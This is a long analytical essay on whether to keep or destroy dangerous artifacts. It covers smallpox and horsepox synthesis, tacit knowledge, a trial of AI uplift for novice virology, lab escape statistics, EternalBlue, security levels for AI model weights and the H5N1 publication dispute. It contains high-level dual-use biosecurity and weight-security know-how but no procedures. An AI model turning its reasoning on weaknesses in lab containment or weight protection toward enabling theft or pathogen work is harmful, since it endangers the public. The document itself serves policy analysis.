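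In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the horsepox paper not only confirmed an assumption but also showed how the team had overcome particular obstacles. Making variola in a similar way would bypass both WHO's controls and the two guarded repositories. Inglesby also rejected the defense that the experiment was useful because it showed what was possible, since that argument could justify creating almost any new danger.

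The team wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. CDC later said that it already had a strain of horsepox and would have shared it. When a holder is known to share its stock of a virus, others can have one less reason to develop ways to remake it. Access to CDC's strain might not have been enough for this team, however. Noyce and Evans (2018) say in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that making the virus also gave them commercial freedom, which a borrowed strain might not have given them.

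WHO's smallpox committee said that the synthesis of horsepox had brought the risk of remaking smallpox virus to the forefront, but the experiment did not settle what to do with the variola stocks. Noyce and Evans concluded that no disease-causing organism can be eradicated forever. That conclusion, like the possibility of hidden stocks, is a better reason to keep vaccines and drugs ready than to keep live variola. A remade virus might also differ from the stored strains, so a drug that worked against the stored strains might not work against the remade virus.

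Lane wanted the stocks destroyed even if the ability to remake the virus made that "moot". He doubted that terrorists would want to make smallpox, because an outbreak would probably spread to their own countries, which would be less able to control it. That risk might deter a group with a homeland to protect, but not one that didn't care who died.

Remaking a virus can also help defenders. In 2021 WHO's committee noted that one country's scientists had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before the country had reported any cases. WOAH has raised the same possibility for rinderpest.

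### Uninventing the bomb

The teams that recreated the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox virus were experts. Whether others could repeat such work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which can be lost even when the written record survives.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons, in a paper that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that the bomb could be "uninvented", in the sense that the necessary skills might vanish if nobody designed or built such weapons for perhaps two generations. A government that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent it, even if it still had the old drawings.

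MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they report that designers insisted computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired.

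The history of the first bombs also suggests that knowing the physics was not enough to build one. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

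It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skills, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a ruinous war. A four-year delay also doesn't show that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, and no government has tested what would happen after a two-generation pause. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other limits to their argument. A later program would know roughly how hard the task was, could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might find a shortcut to a crude device.

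Their argument implies that a government can make disarmament harder to reverse by closing the institutions that keep the skills alive. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops this into a theory of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials, skills and institutions. By this reasoning, what South Africa's bomb designers did next mattered at least as much as their government's destruction of the drawings.

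### What a written protocol leaves out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs, makes a similar case about biology in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She describes how the Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon in Russia and sent it to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received samples and extensive protocols, but it needed five years and a visiting team of the original designers to make the weapon. The instructions had to be adapted to local equipment and conditions, and the result still differed from the original.

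Some of the missing knowledge is held by individuals, who may not know they have it, and some is held by a team and lost when the team breaks up. A holder that destroys its samples but keeps its team together has therefore given up less than it seems. If it keeps the samples but breaks up the team, the samples may be of little use.

Published papers leave out even more than internal protocols. For *Restricted Science* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye interviewed scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute who had created a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. One step failed for two years, and the scientist responsible nearly gave up. Their published paper covered the difficulty in two sentences. A colleague later sat beside her, used the same materials in what he thought was the same way, and got 20 successes to her 2,000.

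Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which could not reproduce 89 percent of the findings from 53 major cancer papers. This is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, because some of those findings may have been wrong.

The Soviet cases are most relevant to a government that wants a reliable weapon in quantity. They are less reassuring about a contagious virus, since a single infected person can start an outbreak. Experts also disagree about how rare the skills are. The working group that advised WHO thought that remaking variola would take a deliberate and sustained effort, but that a skilled technician or even undergraduates who worked with viruses could do it. Noyce and Evans say it would take advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Their view of the difficulty deserves more weight because they had done the closest equivalent, although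 they also had an interest in playing down the danger of having published that work.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Unlike a printed protocol, an AI model can answer questions and suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that this removes the barrier, because the advice is still only words and a novice cannot tell when it is wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025,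 participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants' only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, general use of AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

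| Share of participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although the difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among regular attenders. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success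 on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results fit the argument about tacit knowledge fairly well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group lost some confidence in its tools during the trial. The models also often made mistakes when participants had to choose the right materials.

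But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. And the trial tested beginners, whereas someone with a biology degree and a few years of laboratory experience would be better at spotting bad advice and may be a more realistic worry.

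AI models have advanced greatly since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer tools made for biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held their participants back. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into virologists in eight weeks, but we can infer little from it about what a trained person could do with a model from late 2026. A government deciding whether to destroy or keep a stock should therefore not assume that written records will stay as hard to use as they were in 2025.

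### Retraining a deleted model

Rebuilding an AI model requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, but no rare physical ingredient like enriched uranium. Many of the ideas are public, and engineers take their unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs. In 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but initially held it back. Outsiders built their own version within months of the announcement.

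Computing also gets cheaper. If a model cost $C$ to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of $k$ each year, a group with a budget of $B$ can afford to match it after

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln k}$$

years. Suppose that a model cost $100 million and the cost halves every year. A group with $1 million could afford an equivalent after about 6.6 years, and one with $25 million after two. These figures are illustrative, and the formula ignores the time needed to acquire data and skill. A rival that already has $100 million doesn't have to wait for prices to fall at all. Deleting the weights therefore buys time at most, and much less of it against a rich rival than a poor one.

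Rebuilding a virus from an accurate sequence produces essentially the same virus, but retraining an AI model will probably produce one with similar abilities but different weights, and perhaps different flaws. The retrained model is good enough for someone who wants to misuse those abilities, but not for a researcher who needs to find out why the original behaved as it did.

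## How often does guarded material get out?

The earlier examples used invented rates of leaks and theft because nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers have counted the laboratory accidents that became public, which gives a minimum for the total number of accidents. There are no useful counts of thefts by insiders and hackers, only a few well-documented cases.

### What the accident counts include

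*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, accident databases and news reports. It lists 309 infections acquired in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. An escape was any accidental release beyond a laboratory's containment equipment, whether or not anyone fell ill. The 16 include the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland, which infected no one, and a release from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China. Workers there used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. Sixteen escapes in almost 22 years is about 0.7 a year, but that average gives no useful information about the Maryland or Lanzhou escape.

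Most of the 309 infections did not involve closely guarded material. Half came from one common type of *Salmonella*, including 109 in a single outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three involved the highest-risk class of pathogens, which includes Ebola. Procedural mistakes caused 69 percent of the infections.

The totals also depend on who reports. The United States supplied 238 of the 309 infections, probably because it publishes more of its accidents. A rough check is possible for Canada. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in the whole period. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infection in about six years, or roughly eleven times as many per year. Canada requires laboratories to report such incidents to the government, but many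 countries have no such rule, according to Harper and Ross (2023) in *Lab accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Even a diligent laboratory may miss a case if the same disease is spreading nearby.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period by about three years and counted 712 infections, more than double the earlier total. Its search was also wider, which helps explain the increase, since laboratories surely didn't become twice as dangerous in three years.

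The longest record, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, covers 1,126 reported incidents, of which 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. The true share is probably lower than that 13 percent, because outbreaks are more likely to be reported than single mild infections. The record is more useful for comparing causes. According to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*, the strongest predictor of an outbreak was failing to kill a pathogen fully before people handled it as if it were dead.

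None of these counts is a rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens worldwide, or for how long. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives some of the missing numbers for the United States. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories there sent CDC 639 reports of possible releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. In 2010 the government had approved 10,639 people to work with these materials. If that number was typical of all seven years, there was about one infection per 6,800 worker-years.

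At that rate, a laboratory with 20 approved workers would have an infection about once in 340 years, a yearly risk of 0.3 percent. This is close to the 0.2 percent in the earlier examples, but that figure was for leaks, and most infected workers infect nobody else. The rate must be higher for people who handle live pathogens every day, since some approved workers rarely handle them.

### Three SARS accidents

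WHO declared the SARS epidemic over in July 2003. Within ten months, people had caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

The Singapore patient was a student working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with SARS virus. In Taiwan, a scientist at a military laboratory with the highest level of containment caught SARS while cleaning up a spill, then flew abroad to a conference. Neither infected anyone else, although Blacksell and colleagues list 84 people exposed in the first case and 74 in the second.

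The Beijing outbreak was worse. Staff at the national virology institute treated a batch of virus to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked. A sick researcher traveled home by train, and her mother, who nursed her, caught SARS and died. A hospital nurse also caught it and passed it on. Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases and 747 exposures. Resnik's total of nine, given earlier, probably leaves out two researchers whose infections investigators identified only afterward. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists four cases, apparently only the infected researchers. Experts give three different totals for one of the most closely investigated laboratory outbreaks, so the count for a brucellosis leak in a country with no reporting rule deserves little trust.

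In the Beijing outbreak, staff had taken the virus out of containment themselves, believing it was dead, so better locks would not have stopped it. The SARS infections led the World Health Assembly to pass its first resolution on laboratory biosafety in 2005. It passed a broader one in 2024, but in a later survey, member states still told WHO that they lacked money, common standards and trained staff.

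### The influenza strain that came back in 1977

In May 1977, people in northern China began catching H1N1 influenza, a type that had disappeared twenty years earlier. It reached the Soviet Union that autumn and then spread around the world. Most patients were under about 26, because older people had some immunity from before 1957. The strain closely matched viruses from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes between people, so this virus had evidently been preserved since then, probably in a freezer.

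Some scientists suggested that the virus had survived naturally, in ice or in an animal. Nobody has found such a reservoir, and a virus spreading among animals would have changed. A biological attack seems unlikely, since the strain was fairly mild. A simple laboratory accident would explain the match, but the virus appeared in several places at about the same time, and laboratories in China and the Soviet Union told WHO that they had not been working with it.

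The leading explanation is a vaccine trial that went wrong. An outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. The virologist Peter Palese later reported that a Chinese colleague had told him of trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1 virus. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, also favored a vaccine trial or vaccine development over an ordinary laboratory accident. The evidence is secondhand, and no government has confirmed such a trial.

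If that explanation is right, a holder deliberately took an old virus out of storage for a legitimate purpose and gave it to people, with no break-in or freezer leak involved. An estimate of the risk of keeping a stock therefore has to include what its owners might do with it, as well as the chance that a container fails. The descendants of the 1977 strain circulated among people until a new H1N1 virus replaced them in 2009.

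### An insider and the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher whose sample the FBI had destroyed, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The main scientific evidence was a mixture of rare genetic variants in the letter spores, which the FBI also found in a flask in Ivins's custody and in samples that came from it. A National Academies committee reviewed this work in 2011 and agreed that the results were consistent with the flask as the origin, but said that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI's comparison also relied on samples that laboratories had submitted themselves,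 and not all of them had followed the instructions in the same way. Even if the flask was the source, someone would have had to grow a new batch from it to produce the spores in the letters.

The committee did not examine the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt. An insider still seems the most likely source. But more than 100 people had access to the flask or material from it, and a thief could use an amount of anthrax so small that nobody would notice it was gone. Guards and alarms do little against someone whose job is to handle the material. Employers can screen staff and require them to work in pairs, but the most direct way to reduce the danger is to give fewer people access.

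One disputed case isn't enough to estimate the rate of insider attacks, but it does show that the rate isn't zero and that an estimate based only on accidents will be too low.

### EternalBlue: keep the flaw or report it?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue, a program for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used the program for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA tools. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the program.

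In May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. According to the research organization RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which destroyed data and caused more than $10 billion in damage. NotPetya also spread by other means, so EternalBlue was not responsible for all of that damage.

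American agencies decide whether to keep or disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its current charter in November 2017, a few months after the attacks. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it for review. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies then weigh the danger to the software's users against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and consider the effects on companies and allies. Under the charter, they should disclose the flaw unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and they must reconsider each retained flaw every year. Laboratories in the polio program similarly have to justify keeping their virus. But the deliberations over software flaws are secret, and some flaws are not reviewed because of agreements with the people who supplied them.

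Supporters of keeping software flaws secret say that governments need them to watch terrorists and hostile states, and former officials described EternalBlue as an exceptionally productive source of intelligence. Reporting one flaw also does not stop a rival from using others it knows about. Critics answer that American hospitals run the same software, and that someone else may find the flaw.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 software flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent for the software they examined. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 percent at a yearly rate of 5.7 percent, and about 56 percent at a yearly rate of 15 percent.

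Neither figure includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. The NSA's warning did some good, because anyone who installed the March update had closed the flaw before WannaCry began two months later, but other people still hadn't installed it. Keeping a flaw secret for five years is hard to defend when so many people use the software, and easier to defend when the system is rare and run mostly by adversaries.

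### Why digital theft is different

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. But unlike a military that loses a missile, the NSA still had EternalBlue, and the thieves could give perfect copies to any number of people.

The owner of stolen material may not notice the theft for a long time. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions had lasted for years by the time investigators found them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft of AI weights is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. A developer can also miss unauthorized use. Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission,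 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Size gives model weights one defensive advantage over viruses and short programs. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At an illustrative cap of one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to ordinary work.

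RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some techniques for building better AI models can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

In its 2024 report, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
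|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on guarded servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits built into hardware; four layers |
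| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The levels are expert judgments, not measured rates of theft, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, and others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

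RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a first draft in May 2026, focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as new buildings and hardware. A developer that expects to need SL5 for a model in 2029 would have to start work now.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company's protections are meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states with novel attacks or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This seems to fall somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. In its August report, Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet protect its weights from a determined state, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also uses RAND's levels, but as recommendations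 for models that reach certain capabilities.

There is a large gap between what Anthropic does and what it thinks the industry should do. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy recommends protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4. The August report also gives reasons why protecting model weights is getting harder. Developers are running models in more data centers, some less secure than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defenses. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off other ways to misuse or imitate a model.

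### How many holders, people and years?

The American infection figures allow a rough answer for a laboratory stock. Suppose that $N$ sites each have $w$ approved workers for $n$ years, and that each worker-year carries a probability $q$ of starting an outbreak. While the total risk is small, it is about $Nwnq$. If an outbreak would do harm $H$ and keeping the stock is worth $B$ overall, retention is worthwhile only while

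$$Nwn < \frac{B}{qH}.$$

The left side is the total number of worker-years, so doubling the sites, the staff or the time uses up the allowance equally fast.

We can estimate $q$ by multiplying the infection rate, 1.5 per 10,000 worker-years, by the share of infections that would spread. None of the 11 American infections spread, but with so few cases the share could be as high as 24 percent. Assuming 10 percent gives a $q$ of 1.5 per 100,000. The table shows how long a plan could run if its benefits justified a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of an outbreak.

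| Sites | Workers at each | Years at 1 percent | Years at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 133 | 13 |
| 1 | 20 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

One small laboratory can therefore keep a moderately dangerous stock for decades, but ten ordinary laboratories would reach the same risk limit in a few years. A virus that could kill millions is hard to justify keeping for long, even in one laboratory, unless that laboratory is much safer than average or the benefit is unusually large. These times would be shorter if the figures included theft, insiders and authorized experiments like the suspected vaccine trial of 1977. A holder also can't keep cutting staff indefinitely, because someone has to notice mistakes.

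No comparable figures exist for AI weights. They need guarding for less time than a virus does, because rivals will eventually train an equivalent model. The risk of theft depends heavily on how many sites hold the weights. If a state had a 2 percent chance each year of copying them from any one data center (an invented figure), and the risks were independent, the chance over two years would be about 4 percent with one site and 33 percent with ten. A developer that keeps a dangerous model only for study can store it at a single isolated site, but selling access to millions of customers requires many data centers, all connected to the internet.

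## What happened when scientists were asked to withhold details?

A laboratory or an AI company can limit how many sites hold a dangerous artifact, but a published paper is available to everyone. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave some details out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The board withdrew that advice a little over three months later, and the journals published both papers with their data and methods.

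### The ferret experiments

H5N1 was devastating bird populations but seldom infected people. It had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although the true share may be lower because mild cases often go uncounted. The virus rarely passed between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

Two teams, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that it could. Each altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use in place of people. NIH had funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

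Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in September 2011. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, recount that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that alarmed headlines followed. By the time anyone proposed withholding anything, the general idea was public and only the details could still be protected.

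US officials asked NSABB to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend publication without key details, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but thought the full papers would let others make such a virus. Scientists and health officials who needed the missing details would receive them separately.

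The board had no legal power over the journals, but they and the authors agreed anyway. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a written plan for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Scientists disagreed about the proposal. Supporters of withholding included board member Michael Osterholm and the smallpox campaigner D. A. Henderson, who wrote an article cited in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Some virologists wanted everything published.

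In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also stopped live work with the viruses that had already spread between ferrets. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. The board's chairman was Paul Keim, the geneticist whose duplicate sample had helped the FBI's anthrax case. He called it "an Asilomar moment", after the 1975 conference in California where biologists drew up safety rules for genetic engineering.

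The pause reduced the chance of an accident while it lasted, and removing details from the papers would have made the work harder to copy. Neither measure dealt with the altered viruses already in the two laboratories' freezers.

WHO brought scientists and health officials together in Geneva in February. According to Holtcamp, 22 of them, from 11 countries, signed a letter calling for full publication. The participants heard data that were not yet public and concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details. A few days later the United States asked NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers.

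### The vote in March 2012

The board met on March 29 and 30. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after further scientific review and clarification. The two sides disagreed about the paper's dangers and benefits.

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
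|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No: the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes: they spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the parent strain, which often kills people |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance, vaccine stockpiles and the choice of vaccine strains | Perhaps, but not soon: wild viruses might evolve differently, and watching for laboratory changes could distract from more important ones |
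| What about other countries? | Withholding could make the United States seem to be hiding health information and damage cooperation | Cooperation is essential, but it would not bring the benefits any sooner |

Both groups had read the same manuscript, which now made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) quotes a statement by Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, that ferrets had died only after researchers gave them extremely high doses directly. This somewhat reassured the majority. The minority gave more weight to the parent strain's record in people, and nobody could ethically settle the question by testing the altered virus on people.

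Even the dissenters accepted Kawaoka's paper, because his team had worked with less dangerous strains. Revising the manuscript could not have changed which strains the team used, so in December the board had either not understood that they were less dangerous or given that fact too little weight.

In its report, the majority still told Fouchier to leave out additional information that could help someone make a highly dangerous airborne virus. Osterholm, who voted against publication, complained in a leaked letter that Fouchier had told the board about a further result that was not in the manuscript. He said the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

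### Why the board changed its mind

According to the official account, the board changed its recommendation mainly because of new information. The researchers had clarified their results, and the board had received unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, along with a classified security briefing. Fouchier also had more space in the revised paper to explain how the work could help public health. Outsiders can't judge how much weight the secret material deserved.

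Osterholm accused government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. He had been on the losing side of the vote, so he was not neutral. According to its report, the board heard from public health officials, influenza experts, journal editors and security specialists, but the report does not show whether opponents of publication had a fair share of the time.

International cooperation was another reason, and it would have applied even if the papers had not changed. After hard negotiations through WHO, countries had only recently agreed on a framework for preparing together for pandemic influenza. If American advisers withheld findings that might help countries where H5N1 was circulating, those countries could become less willing to cooperate.

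The practical reason may have mattered most. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the government "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. In its report, the board treats this as a problem for future papers and does not give it as a reason to publish these two.

A simple model shows how the missing system could have reversed the advice even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. Let $B$ be the benefit if everyone has the details, and $H$ the expected harm from misuse. Full publication is worth $B-H$. Partial withholding is worth $\sigma B-\lambda H$, where $\sigma$ is the share of the benefit that survives because the right people still get the details, and $\lambda$ is the share of the harm that remains because the details leak or someone works them out. Withholding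 is better when

$$(1-\lambda)H>(1-\sigma)B.$$

With the invented values $B=10$, $H=6$ and $\lambda=0.2$, withholding is worth 6.8 and full publication 4 if a sharing system preserves 80 percent of the benefit ($\sigma=0.8$). Without a system, $\sigma$ is zero and withholding is worth −1.2, while full publication is still worth 4. The harm needed to justify withholding rises from 2.5 to 12.5. In December the board assumed the government would build such a system, but by March it knew this would not happen soon.

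The new information and the missing system probably worked together. Once sharing the details with only a limited group had become impractical, the board had to choose between publishing them and keeping them from nearly everyone, so it needed much less reassurance to prefer publication.

### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government used European rules on exporting dual-use technology to require Fouchier to get a license before sending his revised manuscript abroad. Murdock and Koepsell say that this delayed publication and complicated the option of withholding details and sharing them selectively. Sending the withheld details privately to a scientist in another country could also count as an export, and US rules were a similar obstacle to sharing details of the American work.

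Fouchier applied in April 2012, and the government soon granted the license. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. His institution continued to dispute in court whether it had needed a license. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

### The botulinum toxin

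In 2013, researchers at California's public health department withheld the sequence of a supposed new botulinum toxin without a government board telling them to. The bacteria they studied came from a baby with botulism.

Their secrecy rested on the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. It could end because a laboratory could test that claim, which turned out to be wrong. No single experiment could have made the instructions in the H5N1 papers safe to publish, although a better drug or vaccine would have made the viruses less frightening. A decision to withhold those instructions might therefore have lasted indefinitely.

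The toxin case still fell far short of good practice, because so few groups could work on the problem. A holder that keeps something secret until a treatment exists should quickly give the material to the people best able to find or test one. A sequence is also easier to withhold than the details of the ferret experiments, because readers can understand the discovery and why it matters without seeing the sequence.

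An earlier botulinum paper, from 2005, analyzed how an attack with the toxin could contaminate the US milk supply. The US health department wanted the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to keep it out of print. The department had no power to block publication, and the journal published the paper anyway. It argued in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer.

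### Why review moved from papers to experiments

By the time an editor receives a manuscript, the experiment is finished. Co-authors have copies, the researchers want credit, and any dangerous virus they made is in a freezer. Removing a paragraph cannot stop that virus from infecting a laboratory worker. If a funder rejects or changes the experiment beforehand, the virus is never made and there are no instructions to withhold.

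NSABB had recommended early review in 2007. The government adopted it on March 29, 2012, the day the board began reconsidering the ferret papers. The policy covered federally funded work that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The ferret experiments would have met both conditions. If a project's risks could not be reduced enough, the funding agency could ask for redaction, classify the research or refuse to pay for it.

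Later rules used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to decide what needed review, and scientists objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to find out whether it should have started. He is right, but early review will still miss some surprises. The mousepox researchers, for example, had not set out to make a virus that could overcome vaccination. A sensible system therefore also needs a rule for stopping work when something unexpected happens.

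Two early surveys by NIH researchers suggest that reviews would not overload ordinary science with paperwork, which was another worry. In one, the researchers screened 3,444 progress reports from 2009 and flagged 2.9 percent as possibly dual use. In the other, they screened 734 research registrations and flagged 1.6 percent for the stricter category, but on closer review found none that would readily help someone cause public harm. The amount of work depends on the definition, though, and the US government changed its definition several times.

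| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Set seven conditions for funding work that could make the virus spread through the air between mammals |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new federal money for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible |
| January and December 2017 | White House guidance, then a health department framework | Allowed such work again after review above the funding agency |
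| May 2024 | Combined dual-use and pandemic pathogen policy | Widened the definition and ended exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work |
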